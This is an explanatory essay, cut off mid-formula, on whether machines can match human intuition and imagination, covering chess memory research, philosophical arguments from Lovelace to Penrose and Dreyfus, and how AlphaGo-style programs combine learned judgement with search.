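# Can Machines Match Human Imagination and Intuition? The Evidence, and What It Implies for Machine Intelligence by 2050

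## What are imagination, intuition and search?

People use imagination, intuition and search to solve problems and make new things, and computers have or imitate these abilities to varying degrees. Intuition is a quick judgement of what is true, good or promising, made without explicit reasoning. Imagination is representing what is not present. Search is generating many candidate moves, answers or designs and keeping those that pass a test. A chess player may use all three in a single turn by sensing that a move looks right, picturing the board after it, and trying out the opponent's replies one by one.

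People agree that computers can search, but disagree about whether they can match human imagination and intuition. Supporters of the matching view think machines can equal or exceed people at both. They reason that imagination and intuition come from experience stored in a brain, so a system with enough experience and a good way of learning from it could have them too. Supporters of the search view think machines will excel mainly at search, while people supply the imagination and intuition by choosing the questions, sensing which approach deserves the effort, and coming up with new concepts.

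In *The Power of Beauty and Elegance*, the mathematician Márton Balázs (2026) treats language models and human mathematicians as competitors. Language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, have colossal knowledge and the computing power to search and combine it. Human mathematicians each know and compute far less, but an intuition for beauty and elegance has guided them through what Balázs pictures as an ocean of possible constructions and theorems. If knowledge and computing power can win in every area, Balázs expects mathematicians to lose their paid role and human mathematics to shrink to an exotic art for the few who enjoy it. Science and engineering would go the same way. If they can't, the profession faces big changes but will still need people. Balázs thinks they can't, at least for many years, because language models seem very far from a useful sense of beauty, and without one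 it is hard to navigate the ocean efficiently. A search without that sense might still reach the good theorems by using more computation, and how much more can partly be calculated.

Burtsev, He and colleagues present a broader version of the search view in *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* (June 2026). They say that AI searches vast spaces and finds unexpected regularities, while people contribute judgement, taste and new ways of thinking. They acknowledge that AI can propose conjectures, but say that most are trivial, already known or false, and that human experts still choose which ones to pursue. They add that the deepest advances often need radically new concepts, and that no AI system had yet invented one. In August 2026, OpenAI reported solutions to ten major open problems in mathematics and the theory of computing, and the mathematician Timothy Gowers discussed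 the mathematical strengths of such models in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*

A judgment about what machines have done so far is different from a prediction. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* (2026) reports that machines have been succeeding where the method is to try a great many things, but also that Gowers expects the models to keep improving quickly and overcome the remaining hurdle. One person can therefore hold the search view about 2026 and the matching view about 2050.

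### Intuition as recognition

The best-known scientific account of intuition favours the matching view. In *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?*, Herbert Simon (1992), a psychologist and AI pioneer, wrote that "intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." His example is an expert cook whose friend asks how long a dish should stay in the oven. The cook answers at once, but admits to having no systematic rule, only intuition and experience. Simon thought this was a correct statement of the theory. A cue in the situation gives the cook access to information in memory, and that information contains the answer. People recognise a friend's face in the same way, without being able to list the features they recognised.

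If that is right, a machine can have intuition, and Simon described how. A programmer writes a large set of if–then rules, called productions. Each rule has a condition, such as a group of symptoms, and an action, such as retrieving a diagnosis. When a situation matches the condition, the program carries out the action, much as a very good index leads a reader to the right encyclopedia entry.

Much of the evidence comes from chess. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud while choosing a move. He found no large difference between masters and weaker players in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked, but masters spent their time on better moves. He did find a large difference in memory. After seeing a position from a real game for about five seconds, grandmasters and masters could put 23 or 24 of 25 pieces back on the right squares.

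In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated the memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner, who each looked at a board for five seconds and rebuilt it from memory. On middle-game positions from real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly at the first attempt, the amateur eight and the beginner four. Chase and Simon then rearranged the pieces from real positions at random. The master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. So masters remember real positions better because they see familiar groups of pieces, or chunks, and remember the groups, not because they have better memories in general. If short-term memory has room for about five chunks, a master who recalls 20 pieces must be storing them four or five at a time.

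The master's score of 16 was well below the 23 or 24 that de Groot reported. Chase and Simon suspected that their choice of positions explained the gap, because several came from the middle of an exchange of pieces. With nine quieter positions, the master's score rose from 62% to 81%, the amateur's from 34% to 49% and the beginner's from 18% to 33%. The master recognised four of those nine games but scored only slightly higher on them, at 83% compared with 79% on the others. The master was therefore relying more on knowledge of patterns than on memory of particular games.

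The 1973 study tested only three players, a very small sample, and one of its findings needed correcting. Gobet and Simon (1996) collected 13 experiments with random boards in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*. In 12 of them, the strongest group remembered more than the weakest; the exception was the 1973 study. The advantage was small, about one extra piece for every 400 points of chess rating, compared with about five extra pieces on real positions. They argue that this supports the recognition account, because a player who has stored more patterns will more often find one that appears by chance on a random board. Their computer simulation of chess memory showed the same effect. A later replication, *Expert Chess Memory*, also supports the existence of chunks, though its masters used substantially larger ones than the master in the 1973 study.

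These experiments measure how well people remember a board, not how well they judge a move. The link between the two is an inference, but a reasonable one, because de Groot found that masters consider better moves without considering more of them. The random boards also suggest that this kind of intuition is limited to situations that resemble past ones, whereas creative work often starts in unfamiliar ones. Whether the intuition should be trusted depends on what people could learn from those past situations.

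### Imagination and the three kinds of creativity

Imagination takes three forms: picturing a scene, simulating what would happen, and forming a new concept. Simon illustrates the first two with a woman on a street who explains to two friends how to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. She has no puzzle with her, so she has to picture the pegs and disks and run through the moves in her head, and her friends must build their own mental versions to follow her. ISAAC, a 1977 computer program that Simon describes, did a modest version of this. It read physics problems in textbook English, formed an internal representation of each situation, and derived and solved the equations.

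Forming a new concept is harder to describe precisely, because the concept may be useful before anyone can define it. Burtsev and colleagues' example is the path integral, the physicist Richard Feynman's way of describing a quantum system by imagining all the ways something could happen and combining them. The idea has shaped modern physics, although mathematicians have never made it fully rigorous.

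The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, sorted new ideas by how people arrive at them. Her three kinds have become standard in AI research:

- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump.
- Exploratory creativity moves around inside an accepted style or theory to find out what it allows. A street artist who draws new portraits every day in the same manner is exploring.
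- Transformational creativity changes the rules of the style or theory, so that ideas become possible which were impossible before. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms. Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring, and opened up a whole branch of chemistry.

Boden thought that AI could model all three, but that combination, the easiest for people, was the hardest for computers. A program could combine ideas "till kingdom come", but it lacked the knowledge of the world needed to identify which combinations had a point. That was a reasonable judgement in 2009. Developers have since trained language models on an immense quantity of internet text, which supplies much of the missing knowledge but does not necessarily solve the problem of choosing well.

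Defenders of the search view put most weight on transformation, but it is unclear whether transformation differs from search at all. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) restates Boden's kinds of creativity as search operations for language models. Exploration changes the candidate solution within fixed rules, while transformation changes the rules that decide which solutions are admissible. One could then say that Kekulé was also searching, but through possible rules rather than possible solutions. Boden knew this argument and kept her distinction because only exploration leaves all the starting rules intact. She conceded that the border is vague, since even a trivial change of rule allows something new.

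For machines, judging new ideas may be harder than producing them. Boden's *Creativity in a Nutshell* describes programs that randomly change their own rules and produce images quite unlike any before them. She writes that making the changes is relatively easy, but it is hard to state aesthetic values clearly enough for the program to pick the good results, so a person, perhaps a gallery visitor, picked them instead. In fields with explicit criteria, such as finding leaks in oil pipelines, the program could select the results itself.

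### The arithmetic of search

A search needs a supply of candidates and a checker, which is anything that can quickly and reliably determine whether a candidate is right. The rules of a game or a proof-checking program can be the checker. With a good checker, the main obstacle is the number of candidates, which grows very fast.

If a player has *b* possible moves at each turn and looks *d* turns ahead, there are *b*<sup>*d*</sup> lines of play to examine. With 35 legal moves per turn, looking six turns ahead means examining 35<sup>6</sup>, or about 1.8 billion, lines. At two seconds a line, that would take about 116 years. If the player's intuition discards all but three moves at each turn, only 3<sup>6</sup>, or 729, lines remain, and examining them takes 24 minutes. Examining 1.8 billion lines would let this player look 19 turns ahead.

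In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Claude Shannon (1950) used a slightly lower figure, about 30 legal moves, and calculated that examining every line of a typical 40-move game would take more than 10<sup>90</sup> years at a million lines per second. One of de Groot's masters, by contrast, had chosen a move after considering 44 positions. Shannon concluded that "a little selection goes a long way", and proposed giving the machine a formula to decide which moves to explore. It would also need a second formula to evaluate the positions it reached when a search stopped before the end of the game. Shannon's rough version added up the pieces, with nine points for a queen, five for a rook and so on, and adjusted for weak pawns and freedom of movement. A master makes both kinds of judgement by intuition. Later programs learned both formulas from experience. The first became known as the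 policy (which moves are promising) and the second as the value (how good a position is).

Intuition and search can partly replace each other. Simon notes that a master who plays many weaker opponents at once hardly calculates, yet plays only a little below tournament strength. A machine can make up for crude judgement by examining far more positions than any person could. But a player who discards moves by intuition will sometimes discard the right one. If the best move survives the cut 95% of the time at each turn, the best line survives six turns only about 74% of the time. Shannon worried about this because a move that seems to give a piece away is often very strong. Search, meanwhile, doesn't help in choosing among results when there is no way to check them.

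In 2026, an AI system found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous statement about functions built from polynomials. According to *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026), the counterexample was quick to check but difficult to find among so many possibilities, and the system appears to have combined extensive search with some sort of learned intuition.

### How current AI systems work

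People wrote Simon's productions and Shannon's formulas by hand. Current systems mostly acquire their rules through training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple connected units, loosely inspired by brain cells. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. When the network makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make it more accurate. Over many examples, the network learns to respond to useful patterns that nobody specified. In an image network, the first layers may detect edges and deeper ones faces. This resembles Simon's recognition closely enough to make the matching view plausible, though there is no simple way to tell from the weights why a network gave a particular output.

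A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. Developers first train it on billions or trillions of examples, then usually train it further by reinforcement learning, which uses a reward to strengthen whatever led to good outputs and weaken whatever led to bad ones. The reward sometimes reflects human preferences. In mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic test, or checker.

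Training of this kind has also taught models to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a riddle as an example: what is dark in the morning light, lives up high until ground, and sits dry until drowned? A model that answered immediately chose a sugar cube and defended its choice with some ingenuity. A model that reasoned first compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with each clue, and settled on the coffee bean. The first answer looks like a poor intuition and the second like the result of a very small search, though that search doesn't explain how the model came up with the three candidates.

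An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a memory or a computer, and to software that lets it plan, act, look at the result and try again until it reaches a goal. Agents make long searches practical because they can continue for many steps with little human supervision.

### Why forecasts depend on the answer

Forecasters often start from the growth of computing power, but how much that growth helps a machine depends on its intuition. In the chess example, a tenfold increase in computing lets a machine look about two-thirds of a turn further ahead if it examines all 35 moves, and about two turns further if it can safely keep only three. A forecast of future ability that counts computing power but ignores how well machines select what to examine could be far too high or far too low.

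The two views also differ on what limits the pace of discovery. If people must keep supplying the questions and new concepts, their time is the limit however many machines are searching, and progress should be fastest in fields with good checkers. If machines can supply the questions and concepts, human time no longer limits discovery, in AI research as much as in mathematics. Experts have found it hard to tell which situation they are in. One of the ten problems that OpenAI solved in August 2026 concerned the growth of certain Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a structure must be before a pattern becomes unavoidable. Gowers had not necessarily expected to see that problem solved in his lifetime.

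## Is there an argument that machines must lack intuition or imagination?

If an argument showed that no machine could have intuition or imagination, nobody would need evidence to choose between the matching view and the search view. People have made several arguments of this kind since 1843. Some would apply to every possible computer, others only to computers that work in a particular way.

### Lovelace and the machine that originates nothing

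The oldest argument is Ada Lovelace's, about the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. In *Notes by the Translator* (1843), she wrote that the Engine could not originate anything: "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." She added that it could follow an analysis but not anticipate mathematical truths, which comes close to denying that it could have intuition. She reasoned that a program's output follows from instructions that a person wrote, so anything original in it came from that person.

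One of Alan Turing's replies in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) addresses a variant of the objection, that a machine can never surprise anyone. Machines often surprised him, because people who know the rules don't automatically know what follows from them. He had written a small program that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he challenged anyone to predict its next reply from the earlier ones. This shows that people can't foresee everything their own instructions will produce, but it doesn't show originality, since a list of random digits is unpredictable too.

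Turing's reply about learning is better. He guessed that a program able to pass for a person in conversation might need a billion binary digits. At his own rate of a thousand digits a day, sixty programmers would need about fifty years to write it. He proposed writing a simple "child" program instead and teaching it, partly with rewards and punishments. The teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside the machine, so it would do things that nobody had known how to order it to do. Developers now train neural networks in much this way, with much the same result.

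If a machine can't be original because people wrote its learning procedure and chose its examples, as a defender of Lovelace might argue, then people can't be original either, since they didn't choose their genes or their teachers. Turing asked who could be certain that their original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching".

Turing left part of the objection open. An idea put into a machine might produce a brief response and then die away, like the note of a struck piano string. He contrasted this with a large enough atomic pile, in which one neutron can start a chain reaction. Turing thought that most human minds produce less than one new idea for each idea they receive, while a few respond with a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could do the same, and admitted he had no convincing argument that it could.

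### Turing on intuition, ingenuity and patience

Twelve years earlier, in his doctoral thesis, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, Turing had divided mathematical reasoning into intuition and ingenuity. Intuition consists of making "spontaneous judgments which are not the result of conscious trains of reasoning". For example, someone may simply see that every whole number breaks down into primes in only one way. Ingenuity is the work of arranging propositions and diagrams so that the remaining intuitive steps are very hard to doubt. A detailed proof of the claim about primes still contains intuitive steps, but they are harder to doubt than the original judgement.

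A formal logic separates intuition from ingenuity more sharply. Mathematicians use intuition once, to accept a fixed set of rules, and after that every step is mechanical. Ingenuity then means choosing which permitted steps to take. A machine can replace ingenuity with what Turing called "patience", listing every possible proof until the right theorem appears.

Trying every possible sequence of reasoning steps can take far too long. If the rules permit ten steps at each stage, there are 10<sup>50</sup> possible sequences of fifty steps, and a machine that checked a billion a second would need about 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> years. In his 1950 paper, Turing wrote that choices about which step to take make "the difference between a brilliant and a footling reasoner", and suggested that a machine could learn some of its rules for choosing from experience.

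Some mathematicians had hoped that a finite set of rules could replace every intuitive judgement in mathematics. Kurt Gödel ended that hope in 1931 with two theorems, which Welch sets out in modern form in *Some Reflections on Alan Turing's Centenary* (2012). They apply to any system that contains basic arithmetic, has axioms a machine could list, and is consistent, meaning that its axioms don't lead to a contradiction. The incompleteness theorem shows that such a system can neither prove nor disprove some statement. The companion theorem shows that it can't prove its own consistency.

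Turing tried to repair the gap by adding the missing statement as a new axiom. Call ordinary arithmetic *T*<sub>0</sub>. Then:

- *T*<sub>1</sub> is *T*<sub>0</sub> plus the statement that *T*<sub>0</sub> is consistent.
- *T*<sub>2</sub> is *T*<sub>1</sub> plus the statement that *T*<sub>1</sub> is consistent, and so on.
- *T*<sub>ω</sub> combines all of these, and *T*<sub>ω+1</sub> adds the statement that *T*<sub>ω</sub> is consistent.

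The labels are ordinals, numbers that let mathematicians keep counting after an infinite series. Turing wanted to know whether every truth of a certain kind would turn up at some stage.

He found that it does for one important class of statements, those of the form "every whole number passes this test", where a machine can carry out the test on any given number. If such a statement is true, some stage proves it, and Turing never needed to go beyond stage ω+1. Yet he called this result "of no value". To write down the axioms of an infinite stage, a mathematician needs a formula that describes the ordinal, and Turing had built a formula that does so only if the statement is true. Anyone who accepts that the formula describes an ordinal has therefore already assumed the statement. His example was Fermat's last theorem, which nobody had yet proved.

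Turing's method still needed intuition for one kind of judgement, whether a formula describes an ordinal, and later work has the same limitation. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024) describes how, in 1962, Solomon Feferman extended Turing's result to every true statement of arithmetic. At each stage he added a stronger principle, roughly that whatever the previous stage proves is true. Some routes through the stages even prove all the truths of arithmetic, but according to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), identifying such a route is harder than identifying the truths themselves.

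No fixed set of rules can settle every question in arithmetic, but it doesn't follow that people can settle the rest. Turing wrote that human intuition is often right but not always, and a machine can make fallible judgements too. In a footnote, he set aside the "most important faculty which distinguishes topics of interest from others". This faculty is close to what researchers now call research taste, the skill of telling which questions are worth pursuing before the results are known. His theorems have no bearing on whether a machine could have it.

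### Lucas, Penrose and Gödel's theorem

Gödel drew a stronger conclusion. In a 1939 lecture he summarised Turing's proof that no machine can decide, for every formula, whether it is provable. According to Big Questions Online's *What Did Turing Establish About the Limits of Computers* (2013), he ended by remarking that "the human mind will never be able to be replaced by a machine." The philosopher John Lucas turned Gödel's own theorem into an argument for that conclusion in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). It runs as follows:

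1. Suppose that a machine can establish exactly the same arithmetical truths as a human mathematician. Its results then form a formal system, *F*.
2. If *F* is consistent, there is a true statement, *G*, that *F* can't prove.
3. The mathematician can see that *F* is consistent, and therefore that *G* is true.
4. So the mathematician can establish something that the machine can't, which contradicts the supposition.
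5. The same reasoning works for any machine, so no machine matches the mathematician.

Penrose concluded that the brain must use physical processes that no computer can reproduce. Calculemus' *Alan Turing* reports wide disagreement about whether people really see the truth of the statements his argument relies on.

The weak step is 3. Gödel's theorem shows only that if *F* is consistent, then *G* is true, and *F* can prove that too. The mathematician outdoes the machine only by knowing that *F* is consistent, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that. *F* covers everything the mathematician could ever establish, and the mathematician might not recognise a full description of it as their own reasoning. People are also bad at noticing contradictions in what seems obvious to them. Gottlob Frege tried to derive arithmetic from principles he took to be laws of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand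 Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction.

Penrose replied that individual mistakes don't matter, because mathematicians can correct them and the argument concerns what they could establish in principle. But a machine can correct mistakes too. Even a mathematician who had corrected every known mistake wouldn't know from that alone that their remaining beliefs were consistent. If the mathematician's reasoning amounts to a consistent system *F*, then by Gödel's theorem *F* can't prove its own consistency.

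Turing had already given two other replies in 1950. The first was that nobody had proved that the limits on machines don't apply to people, who often give wrong answers themselves. The second was that a person who outwits one machine in this way has outwitted only that machine. Another machine could have *G* as an axiom, just as *T*<sub>1</sub> contains what *T*<sub>0</sub> can't prove.

Gödel's theorem also applies only to consistent systems. A language model sometimes makes false statements, so its statements taken together aren't a consistent system. Like a person, it can judge that a set of axioms is probably consistent without a proof. The theorem's limit has not been much of an obstacle in practice, since each of the computer-checked proofs of 2026 is inside a fixed formal system.

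### Knowledge that nobody can state

Other critics started from everyday skills. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and for a given tilt, the curvature of the turn must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists do this without knowing the formula, and learning it doesn't teach anyone to ride.

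Polanyi's point can be turned into an argument that computers can't have skilled judgement. It holds that skilled judgement depends on knowledge people can't put into words, and that programmers can give a computer only what somebody can put into words.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a detailed case of this kind in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and extended it with his brother Stuart in *Mind over Machine* (1986). They argued that people use rules mainly as beginners. A learner driver changes gear at a set speed, while an experienced driver goes by the sound and feel of the car. A beginner at chess counts nine points for a queen, as Shannon's formula did, while a master sees that a position is good. They concluded that programmers who interview experts to collect their rules will get the rules the experts used as beginners.

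Dreyfus also saw a problem of relevance. To apply a rule, one has to know which facts in the situation matter. If knowing that takes another rule, one has to know when that rule applies, and so on without end. He thought people avoid this regress because they have bodies and needs and are already familiar with their situation.

This was a serious objection to the AI of the time, because programmers wrote its rules by hand. Simon's view of the cook suggests one reply, that experts may follow rules unknowingly and a researcher may be able to work them out. Even so, somebody would have to find and write down an enormous number of rules.

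Turing had pointed to a better answer by distinguishing rules of conduct from laws of behaviour. A rule of conduct, such as "Stop at a red light", is one a person can consciously follow. Turing agreed that no list of such rules could cover every situation. A faulty traffic light, for example, might show red and green together. A law of behaviour describes what a person's body does, whether or not the person knows the law. Complete laws of behaviour could therefore govern people even if no list of rules tells them what to do in every situation.

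A trained network's weights and input determine how likely each output is, but nobody has written down rules for making good judgements. The program AlphaGo learned to assess positions in the board game Go without any such rules. The claim that computers can know only what people can state is therefore false.

In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), the Dreyfus brothers accepted that a neural network could learn without explicit rules, but doubted that it would generalise as people do. Any set of examples fits many different patterns. A network will pick the pattern a person would pick only if it treats the same features as relevant, and they thought that might require something like a human body, with human needs and desires. Researchers can test this prediction by observing how networks behave in unfamiliar situations. Language models learn from a vast record of what people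 find relevant, which the networks of 1988 didn't have.

### Predicting from the past and reasoning against the data

A more recent argument, made by Felin and Holweg in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), is about language models in particular. They argue that AI predicts from past data, while people can form theories that contradict the data. A language model learns which words tend to occur together, so it treats a claim as true when its training text repeats it often. But new knowledge often begins with a belief that the available evidence seems to refute. People can hold on to such a belief, work out what would have to be true for it to succeed, and run experiments that produce new evidence. Felin and Holweg argue that a language model can't do this, so it can't produce new knowledge except by chance.

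Their main example is heavier-than-air flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no bird heavier than about 50 pounds could fly, and concluded that a flying machine was impossible. The astronomer Simon Newcomb and the physicist Lord Kelvin were also sceptical. The aviation pioneer Otto Lilienthal died after a crash in 1896. In 1903, nine weeks before the Wright brothers flew, Samuel Langley's machine failed in front of a large audience, and *The New York Times* estimated that success would take one to ten million years.

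Wilbur Wright described himself in a letter as "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". The brothers divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering. They ignored the weight of birds and studied how birds position their wings in a turn. They built a wind tunnel, tested many wing shapes, and found that some of Lilienthal's figures overestimated lift.

The story shows the value of a causal theory, but it doesn't show that the Wrights reasoned against the data. Lilienthal had made many successful glides before the crash, and LeConte's limit came from animals that fly by muscle power. The brothers went against expert opinion more than against the evidence, which they used carefully. Felin and Holweg also acknowledge that they chose a case in which the unpopular belief turned out to be right, and that such beliefs are hard to tell from delusions in advance. A machine can easily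 produce contrarian beliefs, but it is hard to sense which of them deserve an expensive test, and the Wrights' success doesn't show whether a machine could learn to do that.

Felin and Holweg are right that a model trained only to continue text strongly tends to repeat what people usually write. For example, they expect that a model trained only on texts up to 1633 would reject Galileo's view that the Earth moves around the Sun. But further training by trial and reward can favour a correct answer however rarely it appears in the original text, and an AI agent that can run experiments can collect new data. Felin and Holweg hardly discuss these methods, and they concede in a footnote that future AI systems might reproduce the kind of human reasoning they describe.

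Another comparison is harder to dismiss. A language model in early 2024 might train on 13 trillion tokens, or roughly that many words, which is more than 350,000 times the about 36.5 million words a child hears in its first five years. This suggests that children bring something to language learning that the models lack. But it is evidence that models learn inefficiently, not that there is a limit to what they can eventually learn.

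Felin and Sako later restated the argument in *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?* and added examples of failure. In one test, researchers swapped the letters *b* and *u* in the alphabet and asked which letter came next in a sequence. People found this easy, but language models often failed. Many models also gave the wrong answer when told that Alice has four brothers and one sister and asked how many sisters her brother has. The answer is two, because Alice is one of them. These results come from models released up to 2024. They can't support a general claim that models only repeat solutions they have seen, because models solved open mathematical problems in 2026.

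Their evidence about investment fits the argument better. Venture capital firms that rely on data-driven tools tend to choose startups that resemble earlier ones, and those startups are less likely to become major successes. In another study, disagreement among human judges was the best predictor of a startup's eventual value. A tool that has learned from past successes may well overlook something unprecedented.

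Felin and Holweg were arguing partly against the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who told a conference of economists in 2017 that he saw no reason to set limits on what AI could do. In the published version, *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"*, Kahneman (2019) said that the brain is a computer made of meat and that "there is no magic there". He found it difficult to imagine that, with enough data, anything would remain that only humans could do. He noted that AI had mastered Go much sooner than people expected, and he asked the audience to imagine the field in fifty years (2067).

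Kahneman's evidence was about noise, the random variation in people's judgements. When a researcher fits a simple equation to a clinician's many predictions, the equation predicts the real outcomes better than the clinician does, because it applies the clinician's approach consistently. This is good evidence that machines can improve on human intuition in familiar, repeated cases. It isn't evidence about imagination, since an equation that copies a clinician's judgements will never produce the idea of a new disease.

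Kahneman's wider claim depends on the brain being a kind of computer. Felin and Holweg deny that it is, but they don't identify anything the brain does that a computer could not do. Kahneman therefore has the better case on what is possible in principle, though it gives little guidance on when machines will match the brain.

### What the arguments rule out

The Lucas–Penrose argument is the only one that would rule out every computer without also ruling out people. It requires people to know that their own reasoning is consistent, which nobody has shown. On its strictest reading, Lovelace's objection also rules out every computer, but it rules out people too. Turing's thesis shows that no fixed set of rules can settle every question in arithmetic, whether a person or a machine follows them.

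The remaining arguments rule out particular designs. Polanyi and Dreyfus give good reasons to think that programmers can't write out an expert's judgement by hand, and Felin and Holweg give good reasons to doubt a system that learns only from past records and never tests anything. Neither objection rules out a machine that learns from examples, gets rewards for answers that pass a test, and can run its own experiments. Such a machine might still judge badly in situations unlike any it has met, and only trials can show how badly. These trials are easiest to run in games, because results can be checked perfectly against the rules and a program can play as many practice games as its computing power allows.

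## How did game-playing programs learn intuition?

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined an enormous search with judgement that people had written down. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) put its speed at 200 million positions a second and Kasparov's at two. Deep Blue evaluated positions with a much more elaborate version of Shannon's formula. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), programs of this kind also count features that strong players chose, such as king safety and trapped pieces. The search saves time by skipping lines that can't change the decision. Once it finds a reply that refutes a move, for example, it doesn't examine the other replies.

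Deep Blue fits the search view well, because it combined its own speed with judgement that people supplied. Over the next twenty years, programs learned to supply the judgement too.

### AlphaGo's two networks

Deep Blue's method didn't work for Go, in which two players place black and white stones on a 19 × 19 board and try to surround territory. A Go player has about 250 legal moves per turn, compared with about 35 in chess, so there was far more to search. Nobody could write a good formula for evaluating a position, either. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, the game was so subtle that no scientist found successful rules of thumb. The best programs estimated a position's value by playing many quick, partly random games from it and counting the wins, and they reached the level of a strong amateur.

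AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, learned its judgement instead. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained it in three stages:

1. A policy network learned to predict experts' moves from 30 million positions on an online Go server. It predicted 57% of moves correctly in games it had not seen. The best earlier program had managed 44%.
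2. A copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself, and training strengthened the choices that led to wins. The new network beat the original in more than 80% of their games.
3. A value network learned to predict the winner from a single position. When the team trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results, because neighbouring positions in a game are nearly identical and share a winner. So the team generated 30 million positions, each from a different game that the second network had played against itself.

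The second network was already a strong player without any search. It won 85% of its games against Pachi, the best open-source Go program, which simulated 100,000 games before every move. This result supports the recognition account of intuition, because the network had only learned which moves look promising.

One evaluation by the value network was almost as accurate as playing the position out many times with the second policy network, and took 15,000 times less computation.

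AlphaGo combined the networks with search and beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. Silver and colleagues write that AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions in that match than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. In March 2016 a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

AlphaGo's first policy network, which imitated people, was a weaker player than the second but guided the search better. The team's explanation was that people consider a varied set of promising moves, while the second network had learned to concentrate on a single best move. A search needs good suggestions that are different enough to be worth comparing.

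### How intuition guides the search

AlphaGo built up a tree of possible continuations through thousands of simulations. In each one, it followed a line of moves down the tree to a new position, evaluated that position, and used the result to update the averages for every move along the line. At each step it chose the move with the highest score:

score = *Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

Here *Q* is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move, and *P* is the probability the policy gave it before the search. *N* is the total number of visits to all moves in the position, *n* is the number of visits to this move, and *c* is a constant that controls how much the search explores. The second part of the formula is a bonus for moves that the policy gave a high probability or that the search has rarely tried.

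Suppose that *c* is 1.5, that *Q* runs from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, and that the search has made 100 visits in total:

| Move | Average result (*Q*) | Policy's guess (*P*) | Visits (*n*) | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 60 | 1.5 × 0.40 × 10 / 61 = 0.098 | 0.598 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.05 | 4 | 1.5 × 0.05 × 10 / 5 = 0.150 | 0.700 |

The policy rated A eight times as likely as B to be the right move, which is why A has had most of the visits. But B has done slightly better in the few simulations that included it, so the search tries B again.

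If the next simulation of B ends in a clear loss, worth 0, B's average drops to 0.44 and its score to about 0.57, and the search returns to A. If B's average instead stays at 0.55, B gets ten more visits before A has the higher score again (ignoring the other moves). As the visits add up, the bonuses shrink and the averages matter more. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

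The policy therefore determines which moves the search explores first, but the search results can override the policy's ranking. This partly addresses Shannon's worry that a selective search would discard a strong move because it looked bad. The rule never discards a move outright, though the search may take a long time to try a move with a very low *P*.

### How search becomes intuition

AlphaGo's first policy came from human games. A training method called expert iteration removed the need for them. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, compare it to the way people improve at a game. Intuition suggests which lines to study, study corrects the intuition, and better intuition makes the next round of study more productive. In a program, the cycle goes like this:

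1. A network, called the apprentice, plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. In each position, a slow search, called the expert, works out which moves are best.
3. Training adjusts the network until it gives roughly the same answers as the search, but immediately.
4. The improved network guides the next search, which finds better moves than the last one, and the cycle begins again.

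Anthony and colleagues tested the parts of this cycle on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. They first trained a network to imitate a search that simulated 10,000 games per move. Without searching, the trained network won 87 of 162 games against that search. When they used the network to guide the search, the guided version won 97% of its games against the unguided one. Using the network made the search half as fast, but this hardly mattered, because doubling the unguided search's simulations let it win only 56% of its games against the original version.

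DeepMind's team independently developed a similar method for AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report training it for three days on 4.9 million games against itself, with 1,600 simulations per move. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

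The network had two outputs, a set of move probabilities **p** (the policy) and a predicted result *v* (the value). Training made the following penalty as small as possible, together with a small term that discourages large weights:

penalty = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*

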